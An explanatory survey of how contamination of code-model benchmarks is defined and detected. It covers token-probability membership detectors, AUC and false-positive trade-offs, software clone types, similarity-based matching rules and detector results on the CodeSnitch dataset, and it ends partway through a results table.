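# Detecting contamination in code models when code has been reformatted, renamed or cloned

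## How can anyone tell whether a code model has seen a piece of code?

A code model is a language model that has been trained on large collections of source code and can write, complete or repair programs. Developers compare these models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of programming problems with automatically marked answers. The comparison assumes that the problems are new to the model. Contamination undermines this assumption. It means that the model's training data includes benchmark material, or material close enough to count as the same under a stated rule. Contamination is hard to identify in code because a programmer can reformat a program, rename its variables or rewrite its statements without changing what it does.

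*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a typical code benchmark, together with Codex, an early code model from OpenAI. Each of HumanEval's 164 problems gives the model the opening line of a Python function and a docstring (a short description of what the function should do), and the model has to write the body. A marking program runs the completed function against unit tests, 7.7 per problem on average, which check its outputs for given inputs. Results are usually summarised as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes all the tests. If a model makes n attempts at a problem and c of them pass, the estimate for that problem is 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways of choosing b things from a. For k = 1 this reduces to c/n. Chen and colleagues preferred tests, which check only behaviour,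 to comparison with a reference solution because many different programs do the same job and text matching cannot give credit to all of them.

The same team wrote the problems by hand to avoid contamination. Codex had trained on a large fraction of GitHub, the code-hosting site, which already held solutions to existing problem sets. More than ten public repositories, for example, had solutions to problems from the contest site Codeforces, and some of those problems also appear in another benchmark, APPS. Writing problems by hand protects a benchmark only for a while, because the new problems can end up in training data too. HumanEval itself went onto GitHub, where anyone collecting code for a later model could copy it.

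Exposure can raise a score because training rewards memorisation. A language model learns by raising the probability of whatever came next in its training text, so the ideal solution to the training task is to memorise every continuation, as Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) point out in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*. Suppose a model can solve half of HumanEval's 164 problems, or 82, by its own ability. If 30 of the problems were in its training data with their solutions, and the model reproduces all 30 from memory, it solves those and about half of the remaining 134. Its total rises to about 97, and its score from 50% to 59%, with no gain in ability.

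### Searching the data or querying the model

If evaluators can inspect the training data, they can search it directly for the benchmark, a method called corpus search. A common technique cuts a text into overlapping runs of n consecutive words or tokens, known as n-grams, and looks for documents that share them. Carlini and colleagues relied on such a search to check whether GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, had reproduced its training text. They sent 1,800 passages to the model's makers, who looked for places in the training set where all the 3-grams of a passage occurred close together. This loose matching allows for differences in how a text splits into tokens, but it also produces some false hits. The makers ran a plain string search to get exact counts.

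A corpus search determines whether some text is present under a given matching rule, but not whether the model retained anything from it. Few outsiders can run such a search, because developers have become reluctant to disclose what their models trained on, as Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023) observe in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*.

An evaluator who has only the model must infer from its behaviour whether a given piece of code was in its training data. A method for doing this is called a membership detector. Code in the training data is called a member, and any other code is a non-member. The idea comes from privacy research, which is why much of the literature uses the term "membership inference attacks"; other authors use "pretraining data detection". Formally, given a model M trained on a dataset D, the detector guesses whether a snippet x satisfies x ∈ D.

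Most detectors need the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens, so they cannot be used on a service that returns only finished text. Researchers name these levels of access inconsistently. Shi and colleagues call access to token probabilities black-box, while Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Min-K%++*, call it grey-box. Zhang, Li and Ji (2023), in *Code Membership Inference for Detecting Unauthorized Data Use*, let their "black-box" tester also know the model's core architecture and training objectives.

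### Token probabilities and perplexity

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which can be words, parts of words, symbols or runs of spaces. At each position, it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the tokens so far. To score an existing piece of code, the evaluator feeds it to the model and records the probability the model gave to each actual next token. The example below splits the one-line function `def add(a, b): return a + b` into ten tokens. The probabilities are invented, and a real tokenizer might split the line differently.

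| Token | Probability given the earlier tokens | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| `def` | 0.20 | −1.609 |
| `add` | 0.02 | −3.912 |
| `(a` | 0.40 | −0.916 |
| `,` | 0.90 | −0.105 |
| `b` | 0.80 | −0.223 |
| `):` | 0.85 | −0.163 |
| `return` | 0.50 | −0.693 |
| `a` | 0.90 | −0.105 |
| `+` | 0.90 | −0.105 |
| `b` | 0.95 | −0.051 |

The probability of the whole line is the product of the ten numbers, about 0.00038. Products like this shrink towards zero as the code gets longer, so it is easier to add logarithms and divide by the number of tokens N. The result is the average log-probability:

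L(x) = (1/N) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here the logarithms sum to −7.88, so L(x) = −0.788. Perplexity is the same quantity turned round and taken out of logarithms:

perplexity(x) = exp(−L(x))

For the toy function, the perplexity is exp(0.788), or 2.20. Roughly, the model was as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing among 2.2 equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity means more predictable text, and a perplexity of 1 means the model gave every token a probability of 1. Most of the surprise in this line comes from the name `add`, and once that is known, the rest is almost fully determined.

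### The standard scores

The simplest detector uses raw perplexity. Training raises the probability a model assigns to its training text, so a snippet with low perplexity (equivalently, a high L) is more likely to be a member. But code can be predictable for other reasons. Carlini and colleagues found that low perplexity also picks out text that keeps repeating a phrase and text too common to be informative, such as the numbers from 1 to 100. Code contains a lot of similarly predictable text. Li, Wei and colleagues (2025) note in *Are AI Coders Snitches?* that in Python, `in` tends to follow a `for` because the grammar requires it, whatever the model trained on. A large model is also typically trained on each document only once among trillions of tokens, so membership affects perplexity much less than these differences in predictability do.

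The other scores are meant to separate how familiar a snippet is to the model from how easy it is to predict. Li and colleagues sort the seven general detectors into two groups. Perplexity, zlib, Min-K% and Min-K%++ are direct scores, which aggregate or rescale the model's own token probabilities for the snippet. The reference, neighbour and ReCaLL scores are comparison-based, which means they compare the snippet's score with a second score. Several of the seven are still used as baselines in new work, such as perplexity, a reference model, Min-K% and Min-K%++ in *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026). In the formulas below, a higher score is always stronger evidence that the snippet was in the training data.

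**zlib.** This score takes its name from a standard file-compression program, which shrinks repetitive text a lot and varied text only a little. With z(x) for the compressed length in bytes,

zlib score = L(x) / z(x)

The toy function compresses to about 35 bytes, so its score is −0.788 / 35, or −0.0225. Because L is negative, a larger z moves the score up towards zero, so if two snippets are equally predictable to the model, the one that compresses worse is more suspicious. However, L is an average per token, whereas z grows with the length of the code, so a long function scores nearer to zero than a short one of the same perplexity. This could hardly matter for Carlini and colleagues, who introduced the comparison and applied it to samples that were all 256 tokens long, but it can matter for code benchmarks, where functions vary in length.

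**Reference model.** Here a second language model R supplies the estimate of difficulty:

reference score = L(x; M) − L(x; R)

If a smaller model gives the toy function an average of −1.10, the score is −0.788 + 1.10, or 0.31. The second model should be as good a judge of ordinary code as the first without having memorised the same examples. One can train it on separate data or, with less work, use a smaller model from the same family, which has less capacity to memorise. Li and colleagues give the example of comparing StarCoder2-7B with StarCoder2-3B, code models with about 7 and 3 billion parameters. But a larger model is usually better at code in general, and the score does not separate that advantage from memorisation.

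**Neighbour comparison.** Mattern, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison*, wanted to do without a reference model, because a good one requires data that closely resembles the training set. They make small edits to the text instead, and compare the original with the n edited versions x̃₁, …, x̃ₙ:

neighbour score = L(x) − (1/n) Σ L(x̃ᵢ)

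Their neighbours come from a second, word-filling model that swaps single words for plausible substitutes. The argument is that any sensible model of the language should find such a neighbour about as likely as the original, so a much better score for the original points to memorisation. This works well for English sentences but is less reliable for code. The example in Li and colleagues turns `return a + b` into `return a - b`. Suppose that the minus sign gets a probability of 0.03 where the plus sign had 0.90, and that nothing else changes. The neighbour's average is then −1.129, and the score is 0.34. But any competent model would assign a low probability to subtraction in a function named `add`, whether or not it had seen this function in training.

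**ReCaLL.** The name stands for relative conditional log-likelihood. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *ReCaLL*, place a prefix P in front of the snippet, made of texts known to be non-members, and measure how the snippet's average log-probability changes:

ReCaLL score = L(x | P) / L(x)

Xie and colleagues expect an unfamiliar context to disturb memorised text more than text the model did not know, though they admit that the theory behind this is thin. In their example, a member falls from −3 to −4, a ratio of 1.33, and a non-member from −3 to −3.3, a ratio of 1.1. Li and colleagues write the score as a difference, L(x) − L(x | P), which gives 1 and 0.3. Both versions rank the member higher here, but they can disagree on other pairs. A snippet that drops from −1 to −1.5 has a higher ratio than one that drops from −3 to −3.9 (1.5 against 1.3), but a smaller difference (0.5 against 0.9).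 Both versions need text known to be non-member for the prefix, and Xie and colleagues suggest using text written after the model's training ended or newly generated text. *Detecting Training Data of Large Language Models via Expectation Maximization* (2024) points out that the original procedure also assumes that all non-members work equally well as prefixes.

**Min-K%.** Shi and colleagues ignore the easy tokens altogether. Their hypothesis is that unseen text usually contains a few tokens that take the model by surprise, and that text from the training data contains fewer of them. So they keep only the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, a set S, and average over those:

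Min-K% score = (1/|S|) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), for the tokens xₜ in S

They settled on K = 20. In the toy function, this leaves two tokens, `add` and `def`, and a score of (−3.912 − 1.609) / 2 = −2.76. The closing brackets and repeated variable names no longer affect the score. However, *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that Min-K% tends to misclassify unseen text made of common words as training data.

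**Min-K%++.** A token can have a low probability because the model expected something else, or because many continuations were reasonable at that point. Zhang and colleagues correct for this by standardising each token's log-probability against the model's whole distribution at that position:

token score = (log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) − μₜ) / σₜ

where μₜ and σₜ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability over the vocabulary, with each candidate weighted by its own probability. The snippet's score is the average over the K% of tokens that come out lowest. To see the effect, take a true token with probability 0.2. If eight other candidates have 0.1 each, the true token is the model's favourite, and its score is +2. If a single rival has 0.8, the score is −2. Plain Min-K% treats the two cases alike. The reasoning behind the correction is that training tends to turn the training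 text into a local peak of the model's distribution, so the telling thing is whether a token stands above its alternatives, however low its probability. The price is that the evaluator needs the full distribution at every position, which many commercial services withhold.

Researchers have also built detectors specifically for code. CodeMI, from Wan, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Does Your Neural Code Completion Model Use My Code?*, trains "shadow" models on data that the tester knows and records how high each true next token ranks among their predictions. It then uses those ranks to train a classifier that separates code in the training data from code that wasn't. Ranks are more practical than probabilities because a completion service may show only an ordered list of suggestions. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Gotcha! This Model Uses My Code!*, take a similar approach, but their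 classifier uses the model's input, its output and the true continuation. Both methods depend on how well the shadow model imitates the target model. *Effective Code Membership Inference for Code Completion Models via Adversarial Prompts* (2025) argues that a shadow model for a large commercial model is expensive to train, while a small one often behaves differently from the target.

### From a score to a verdict

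To turn a score into a verdict, the evaluator picks a threshold λ and declares every snippet with a score of at least λ a member of the training data. The formulas do not determine λ. In a test on books, Shi and colleagues chose it using 50 books that a related model was known to have memorised and 50 that appeared too late to be in the training data. A benchmark evaluator may have no such set.

A threshold's true positive rate is the share of members that the detector flags, and its false positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags. Suppose four members have average log-probabilities of −0.5, −0.7, −0.9 and −1.6, and four non-members have −0.6, −1.1, −1.4 and −1.9. A threshold of −1.0 flags three members and one non-member, so the true positive rate is 75% and the false positive rate is 25%. A stricter threshold of −0.55 lowers the false positive rate to zero but also lowers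 the true positive rate to 25%.

The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it, the AUC, equals the chance that a random member scores above a random non-member, so it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The example has four members and four non-members, which makes 16 pairs. The member at −0.5 scores above all four non-members, those at −0.7 and −0.9 score above three each, and the one at −1.6 scores above one. The member therefore scores higher in 11 of the 16 pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.69.

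The AUC can be computed without choosing a threshold, but this is also its weakness. Suppose a second detector ranks one non-member at the top, then all four members, then the other three non-members. Each member outranks three non-members, so the AUC is 12/16, or 0.75, which looks like an improvement. But if no false positives are allowed, the second detector catches no members, while the first catches one in four. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, object to the AUC because it averages over all false positive rates, including those above 50%, at which no one would use a detector. They recommend reporting the true positive rate at a fixed, low false positive rate, such as 0.1%.

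The rarer members are, the lower the false positive rate has to be. If 10 of 1,000 functions are members, a detector that finds 30% of members at a false positive rate of 5% will flag three members and about 50 non-members, so nearly all of its flags will be wrong. Measuring a low false positive rate also requires many non-members. With only four, the measured rate can change only in steps of 25 percentage points, and measuring a rate of 1% requires at least a hundred.

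### Seen in exactly this form

All of these scores are computed on an exact sequence of tokens, and researchers check them against labels that count a snippet as a member only if that exact text was in the training data. Li and colleagues call this the verbatim assumption. Suppose the training data contains the `add` function, and the evaluator tests `def plus(x, y): return x + y`. The two functions behave identically, but under the verbatim assumption the second is a non-member. Its token probabilities also differ, because the names are new and every later token follows a different context. Changing the layout can also change the token sequence. Chen and colleagues gave Codex separate tokens for runs of spaces of different lengths, so for that model a function with new indentation is a new sequence.

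The assumption that code counts as seen only if the exact string was in the training data fits contamination badly, though it gives the definite answers needed to compute an AUC. A benchmark like HumanEval scores code on its behaviour, and a model trained on a solution with different variable names may be nearly as well prepared for the test as one trained on the exact text. Li and colleagues add that anyone who wanted to hide the use of some code could escape a verbatim rule just by reformatting it. They propose borrowing a looser rule from software engineering, which has long sorted near-copies of code into clone types.

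## When does altered code count as the same code?

Software engineers call similar pieces of code "clones". They look for clones mainly because a bug fixed in one copy survives in the others. The clone types that Li and colleagues borrow took their familiar form in two publications. *Comparison and Evaluation of Clone Detection Tools* (Bellon, Koschke and colleagues, 2007) defined Types 1 to 3 by how closely the program text matches, to provide common terms for an experiment comparing six clone-finding tools. *A Survey on Software Clone Detection Research* (Roy and Cordy, 2007) listed these types along with a fourth, for code that does the same job in a different way.

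### One function written five ways

The function below adds the whole numbers from 1 to n. It and its variants are lightly adapted from an illustration by Li and colleagues.

```python
def sum_n(n):
    total = 0
    i = 1
    while i <= n:
        total += i
        i += 1
    return total
```

A Type-1 clone differs only in whitespace, layout and comments:

```python
def sum_n(n):
    total=0
    i=1          # first number to add
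    while i<=n:
        total+=i
        i+=1
    return total
```

A Type-2 clone may also differ in names, in types and in literals, which are values written directly into the code, such as 0 and 1:

```python
def add_up(limit):
    s = 0
    j = 1
    while j <= limit:
        s += j
        j += 1
    return s
```

In a Type-3 clone, someone has also added, removed or changed statements. One extra line is enough:

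```python
def sum_n(n):
    total = 0
    i = 1
    while i <= n:
        total += i
        i += 1
    print("Sum finished")
    return total
```

A Type-4 clone does the same job with different syntax. Here a formula replaces the loop:

```python
def sum_n(n):
    return n * (n + 1) // 2
```

The Type-2 definition covers every Type-1 clone, and the Type-3 definition covers every Type-2 clone. Tronicek (2026) points out that Type 4 differs from the other three because it does not require any similarity of text.

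### Where the types blur

Type 1 is nearly unambiguous. A tool strips out comments and layout and compares what remains, but Python needs some care because its indentation has meaning. For example, if `i += 1` moves four spaces to the left, it falls outside the loop, and the function never finishes for any n of 1 or more.

To test for Type 2, a tool can replace every name with one placeholder and every literal with another. BigCloneBench, a collection of about eight million pairs of Java functions, classifies its pairs this way. But this test also accepts code that behaves differently. If the line `total += i` becomes `total += n`, both versions reduce to "name += name", so the new function counts as a Type-2 clone, even though for n = 5 it returns 25 and the original returns 15. Bellon and colleagues describe a stricter variety, the parameterised clone, in which each name in one version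 corresponds to exactly one name in the other. If the literals also stay the same, this kind of renaming doesn't change the code's behaviour.

Type 3 needs a threshold, since any program can become any other if enough statements change. Bellon and colleagues found no agreed similarity measure on which to base one. They put every match that was not Type 1 or Type 2 into Type 3, and Stefan Bellon judged which of a sample were real clones. They also note that Type-3 similarity, unlike Type-1 and Type-2 similarity, is not transitive. Suppose the threshold is 70% shared lines. If one programmer changes two lines of a ten-line function and a second programmer changes two other lines of the result, each new version shares 80% of its lines with the one before it and counts as its clone. The last version shares only 60% of its lines with the original, so it does not count as a clone of the original.

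Svajlenko and Roy (2015), in *Evaluating Clone Detection Tools with BigCloneBench*, address the missing boundary between Type-3 and Type-4 clones by dividing them into bands by similarity. They remove Type-1 and Type-2 differences, measure the share of each function's lines and the share of its tokens that also appear in the other function, and use the smallest of these figures as the pair's similarity.

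| Category in BigCloneBench | Similarity | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | identical after removing layout and comments | 35,787 |
| Type-2 | identical after also replacing names and literals | 4,573 |
| Very strongly Type-3 | 90% to just under 100% | 4,156 |
| Strongly Type-3 | 70% to just under 90% | 14,997 |
| Moderately Type-3 | 50% to just under 70% | 79,756 |
| Weakly Type-3 or Type-4 | below 50% | 7,729,291 |

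On this measure, the version of `sum_n` with the added message scores 86%, because 25 of its 29 tokens match the original. A second variant of the original starts `total` at 1 and replaces `total += i` with `total *= i`, so it computes a factorial. The new starting value does not count as a difference because it is a literal, so six of the seven lines match, which is also 86%. Both variants are "strongly Type-3", but for n = 5 the first returns 15 and the second returns 120.

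The lowest band holds 98% of the pairs, but many of them are less similar than its label implies. Human judges marked individual functions as performing a task, such as "copies a file", and the dataset paired every function with every other marked for the same task. A function that uploads a file to a server also counted as copying a file. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul (2025), in *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection*, checked a random sample of 406 pairs from this band by hand and found that 93% were not functionally similar. Often the two functions shared a minor step but had different main purposes.

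No general test for Type-4 clones can exist, because Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they compute the same function. Proofs about particular pairs are still possible, and it is easy to prove that the loop and the formula agree for every n from 0 upwards. At n = −2, however, the loop never runs and the function returns 0, while the formula gives (−2 × −1) / 2 = 1. Whether the two are Type-4 clones therefore depends on whether the code is meant to handle negative inputs. Benchmarks avoid the problem by checking only the inputs in their tests.

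Definitions of code clones differ, and people also disagree about which pieces of code are clones. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul trace the usual definition, that clones are pieces of code "similar to each other according to some definition of similarity", to a joke at a workshop. Roy and Cordy mention an experiment in which three experts disagreed about more than 60% of the clones a tool had reported.

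### Jaccard similarity

Many studies avoid clone types and measure overlap instead. A common measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of elements that two sets share divided by the number of elements in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Jaccard similarity runs from 0 for sets with nothing in common to 1 for identical sets. The elements can be lines, n-grams or tokens, and the choice strongly affects the score. *On Inter-dataset Code Duplication and Data Leakage in Large Language Models* (Hernández López, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses identifiers and literals. The original function gives the set {`sum_n`, `n`, `total`, `0`, `i`, `1`}. The Type-3 version has the same six elements plus `print` and `"Sum finished"`. The sets share six elements out of eight, so J = 6/8 = 0.75.

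The tool also compares the sets with repeated elements counted each time they occur. Counted this way, the original has 13 elements and the Type-3 version has 15, so their similarity is 13/15, or 0.87. The tool reports a duplicate when both similarities pass a preset threshold. These two functions count as near-duplicates at a threshold of 0.7 but not at 0.8.

The same measure scores the Type-2 clone, a renamed copy, lower than the formula, which works on a different principle. The clone shares only `0` and `1` with the original, out of ten elements in all, so its similarity is 0.2. The formula shares `sum_n`, `n` and `1` out of seven, so its similarity is 0.43. If the tool replaced all names with a placeholder first, the renamed copy would score 1.

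Jaccard similarity also falls when the two items differ in size. If a training file of 700 distinct lines contains all seven lines of `sum_n` word for word, the Jaccard similarity over lines is only 7/700, or 0.01. To match the output of their tools against known clones, Bellon and colleagues used both the Jaccard formula and a one-sided measure, which divides the number of shared lines by the number of lines in one fragment. Dividing by the lines of `sum_n` gives 7/7, or 1. A search for benchmark functions in whole files needs a measure like this, unless the files are first split into functions.

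### Contamination depends on the matching rule

Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2025), in *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, give a definition of contamination with a gap in it for the matching rule:

f(M, x) = 1 if some x′ in D_M has b(x, x′) = 1, and f(M, x) = 0 otherwise

A model M is contaminated by a test item x, written f(M, x) = 1, if its training data D_M contains an item that counts as the same as x. The researcher chooses the function b, which returns 1 if two items count as the same. Fu and colleagues don't specify b, partly because developers filter, clean and deduplicate their datasets, so models train on slightly different versions of the same material.

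The five versions of the function illustrate the effect of b. In this example, the test item is the original `sum_n`, the training data contains only one related piece of code, and the Type-3 rule uses a threshold of 70% on the BigCloneBench measure.

| Related code in the training data | Verbatim rule | Type-1 rule | Type-2 rule | Type-3 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original | contaminated | contaminated | contaminated | contaminated |
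| New spacing and a comment | clean | contaminated | contaminated | contaminated |
| New names | clean | clean | contaminated | contaminated |
| One added statement | clean | clean | clean | contaminated |
| The formula | clean | clean | clean | clean |

The model is the same in every column. If a benchmark has five problems and the training data contains one relative of each solution, each differing in one of these five ways, the share of contaminated problems is 20% under the verbatim rule, then 40%, 60% and 80% as the rule widens. Fu and colleagues would call this benchmark partially contaminated under every rule, since at least one item matches, and fully contaminated under none. A report that a benchmark is "5% contaminated" is hard to interpret unless it also states b.

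### From matching code to matching tasks

Widening the definition of a match from one clone type to the next still misses some benchmark contamination, because a benchmark problem is a task that different programs can solve. Suppose the training data contains the instruction "add up the numbers from 1 to n" with a solution that uses the formula n(n+1)/2, while the benchmark's reference solution uses a loop. A comparison of the two solutions finds no Type-3 clone, yet the model was trained on both the problem and a correct answer. *TRACER* (Di, Huang and Zhang, 2026) objects to clone detection on the grounds that correct solutions to the same task may share little syntax. Clone detection can also match code that does not solve the task. A factorial function is a strong Type-3 clone of the loop that adds the numbers, but it would fail the summation tests.

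A match also doesn't show that anyone copied the code. Roy and Cordy note that two programmers can produce Type-4 clones by implementing the same logic separately, and that "accidental" clones appear when programmers use the same library for similar purposes. Wagner and colleagues (2016) studied this kind of code in *How are functionally similar code clones syntactically different?*, using programs from coding contests, where many people solve the same problem. With a function as short as `sum_n`, two people could easily write the same seven lines, down to the names `total` and `i`. Coincidence becomes a less plausible explanation as the code gets longer and contains more arbitrary choices. Copying is also very common. Hernández López and colleagues cite a study of 4.5 million GitHub projects, which found that 70% of the code consisted of clones of files created earlier.

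Di and colleagues compare task descriptions. Their system, TRACER, finds benchmark tasks in the data used to fine-tune a model. It uses a language model to sort pairs of tasks into four categories.

| Category | Definition | Benchmark task | Training task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionally identical | Same goal, with equivalent inputs and outputs, so that solutions are interchangeable | Return the largest element of a list of integers | Find the largest number in an array |
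| Nearly identical | Same underlying problem, with minor differences in constraints, format or extra requirements | Return the largest element of a list of integers | Return the largest value in a non-empty list and its index |
| Shared logic | Different goals, but the same core algorithm or reasoning | Return the longest string in a list, and break ties alphabetically | Print the longest string in a list |
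| Unrelated | No meaningful overlap in purpose or method | Reverse a string | Find the shortest path in a weighted graph |

Two tasks are functionally identical if the solution to one would solve the other without changes. The border between "nearly identical" and "shared logic" is less clear. Di and colleagues use the two longest-string tasks in the table as their example of shared logic, but these differ only in a rule for ties and in whether the function prints or returns its answer, so by the definitions they look nearly identical. Summation and factorial would be a clearer example of shared logic, because both build up a result in a loop but have different goals. Still, two annotators who labelled pairs independently reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect), so people can apply the categories fairly consistently.

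Di and colleagues also exclude trivial tasks from the contamination count, such as those that a single built-in function can do. These tasks appear in so many tutorials and exercises that finding one in both datasets is weak evidence of a leak. Python's `max` finds the largest element of a list in one call, so the pair that illustrates "functionally identical" would drop out of the final count even though its two tasks are the same.

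The measured amount of contamination depends heavily on which categories count as the same code. Di and colleagues labelled 540 pairs for their test set: 29 were functionally identical, 108 were nearly identical, 128 had shared logic and 275 were unrelated. If only functionally identical tasks count as contamination, the share is 5%. Adding nearly identical tasks raises it to 25%, and adding those with shared logic raises it to 49%. These percentages can't be applied to whole datasets, because the pairs came from a pool that the researchers had already filtered for similarity.

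### How wide should the rule be?

A narrow rule, such as verbatim or Type-1 identity, has the advantage that everyone who applies it gets the same answer. It also separates contamination from ordinary learning. A good code model should apply methods from one problem to another. If shared logic counted as contamination, a model that had learned from factorial programs to build up a result in a loop would be contaminated for summation too. Under such a wide rule, hardly any trained model could count as clean, and "contamination" would no longer indicate a fault in the evaluation.

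A broad rule would count altered copies as the same code because training on a renamed solution may prepare a model for the test almost as well as training on the exact text. A rule that counts only verbatim copies can also miss contamination that no developer tried to hide, since an automatic formatter or a cleaning step can alter every file in a dataset.

The broad rule is easier to defend for Type-1 changes and consistent renaming. A program can check for both exactly, so including them adds no uncertainty, and a model that recalls a solution under new names has hardly transferred a method. For shared logic, the narrow rule is more convincing, since applying a known method to a different goal is part of what the benchmark is supposed to test. Changed statements and nearly identical tasks are harder to place. The answer for them depends on whether training on the variant raises the model's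 chance of solving this particular problem by more than it raises the chance on new problems of the same kind. If it does, the score overstates the model's ability. Only experiments can settle this, and the results may differ between models and between kinds of change.

### Auditing a licence and evaluating a model

Definitions of a clone have depended on their purpose. Bellon and colleagues were interested in software maintenance, so they accepted only clones that a programmer could replace with a call to a shared function, and ignored anything under six lines. Svajlenko and Roy required at least six lines and 50 tokens. This would exclude the original `sum_n`, which has 25 tokens, although it is a plausible benchmark problem. Using a rule made for another purpose can make results unreliable. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul reviewed 179 papers that used BigCloneBench, which was designed to test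 the detection of code with similar text. In 139 of them, researchers had used it to evaluate the detection of code with similar function, and the faulty labels put their results in doubt.

A licence auditor looks for copied code to check whether a model's developer or users have respected the terms on which programmers released it. Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, built a tool that traces generated code to possible sources in the training data. They separate three questions: where a fragment may have come from, whether the model has retained its training data, and whether the reuse amounts to plagiarism. Similarity alone cannot settle the last question, which also depends on attribution, licences and context. They restrict their tool to Type-1 and Type-2 clones. A fragment that resembles its possible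 sources only as a Type-3 or Type-4 clone may be a reworking of one program or a generalisation from many, in which case it has no single source. They also point out that copyright does not protect algorithms, which makes infringement hard to prove when the text differs.

An evaluator wants to know whether a model's score reflects its ability, so it doesn't matter who wrote the code first. Suppose two students independently write identical versions of `sum_n`, and one ends up in the training data while the other becomes a benchmark's reference solution. The evaluator has a problem because the model has trained on the answer, but an auditor has no complaint because nobody copied anything. Now suppose a developer takes a long module under a restrictive licence and rewrites parts of it to do a different job. This should interest the auditor, but it need not interest the evaluator unless the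 module solves a benchmark task.

Evaluators and auditors also need different evidence. A Type-1 comparison ignores comments, which suits an evaluator because comments don't affect whether a program passes its tests. But for an auditor, a comment containing another programmer's name or spelling mistake may be the best evidence of copying in the file.

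## How reliable are membership detectors on code that nobody has altered?

The choice of matching rule causes no problems when an evaluator gives a detector some code exactly as it appeared in the training data. Accuracy on unaltered code is the baseline for judging the effects of reformatting or renaming. Measuring that accuracy requires code that was in a model's training data (members) and code that was not (non-members), and the non-members are harder to assemble correctly.

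### The CodeSnitch test

Li and colleagues built CodeSnitch, a dataset of 9,600 functions in Python, Java and C++, to test membership detectors. Each language has 1,600 members and 1,600 non-members. The members come from The Stack, a documented source of training data for the StarCoder family of code models, and the DeepSeek-Coder corpus, a documented source for the DeepSeekCoder family.

Li and colleagues used dates to choose the non-members. They took functions from GitHub projects that began after 1 January 2024 and had more than 10,000 stars, and from recent code changes. They also listed library functions that first appeared after that date and looked for code that calls them, since a model is unlikely to have trained on calls to functions that did not yet exist. They removed functions with matching signatures, then checked normalised code and found no duplicates between the members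 and non-members. They concede that the non-members may still include near-copies of older code.

The tests covered eight models: SantaCoder, two sizes of StarCoder2, two of CodeLlama and three of DeepSeekCoder. The detectors were the seven general ones and two designed for code: CodeMI, which uses shadow models, and AdvPrompt-MIA, which *Effective Code Membership Inference for Code Completion Models via Adversarial Prompts* proposes. AdvPrompt-MIA has the model complete a function from its original opening and from 11 rewritten openings that behave the same, then trains a classifier on the similarity of the completions and on their perplexity. The table gives the Python results, averaged over the models.

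| Detector | AUC | Members flagged at a 5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.612 | 10.6% |
| Min-30% | 0.608 | 10.3% |
| Min-30%++ | 0.595 | 11.5% |
| zlib | 0.589 | 9.5% |
| Reference model (four models only) | 0.583 | 14.0% |
| Neighbour comparison | 0.574 | 9.0% |
| AdvPrompt-MIA | 0.565 | 9.0% |
| CodeMI | 0.511 | 0.0% |
| ReCaLL | 0.796 | 28.1% |

At a 5% false positive rate, random guessing would flag 5% of members. Perplexity flags slightly more than 10%, and even ReCaLL flags less than 30%.

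Results also depend on the language and length of the code. On StarCoder2-7B, perplexity had an AUC of 0.541 for C++, 0.608 for Python and 0.660 for Java. In a separate comparison by length on the same model, its AUC was 0.536 for functions averaging 150 tokens and 0.615 for those averaging 250. The detectors did not improve consistently on longer functions. The weak result for short functions is a problem for anyone checking a benchmark, because benchmark solutions are often short.

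### Why Min-K% gains nothing on code

On code, Min-K% does no better than plain perplexity, which Li and colleagues attribute to variable names. When a programmer first declares a variable, the model has little basis for predicting its name, which could be `total`, `s` or `result`. The actual name therefore gets a low probability in both members and non-members. Because Min-K% uses only the least probable tokens, its score depends largely on the tokens whose probabilities differ least between the two groups.

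Li and colleagues offer this as a likely cause. Recomputing the score without first declarations would be a direct test of it.

Their explanations for the other weak scores are more tentative. They suggest that compressed size is a poor measure of code complexity, which would undermine the zlib score. They suspect the reference score is weak because the larger model is generally better on common code. Results for the reference score vary a lot between models. CodeLlama-13B with CodeLlama-7B as its reference gives 0.494, which is no better than guessing, while DeepSeekCoder-33B with the 1.3B version gives 0.656. The second pair differs much more in size, which may matter, but two pairs are too few to tell.

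### New code or unseen code?

All the non-members in CodeSnitch are newer than the members. A model that had memorised nothing would still predict old code more easily, because its training data covers the older libraries and naming habits. Perplexity would then score members above non-members, and the AUC would exceed 0.5 without detecting membership. Choosing functions that call new libraries makes the labels more trustworthy but worsens this problem.

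Li and colleagues examined the problem in a later revision of their study. They kept 600 of the original members, paired them with 600 non-members from each of three periods, and used the same eight models throughout.

| Origin of the non-members | Perplexity | Min-30%++ | Reference | Neighbour | ReCaLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CodeSnitch | 0.578 | 0.585 | 0.590 | 0.574 | 0.786 |
| Late 2025 | 0.629 | 0.666 | 0.566 | 0.567 | 0.679 |
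| January to July 2026 | 0.738 | 0.756 | 0.542 | 0.564 | 0.730 |

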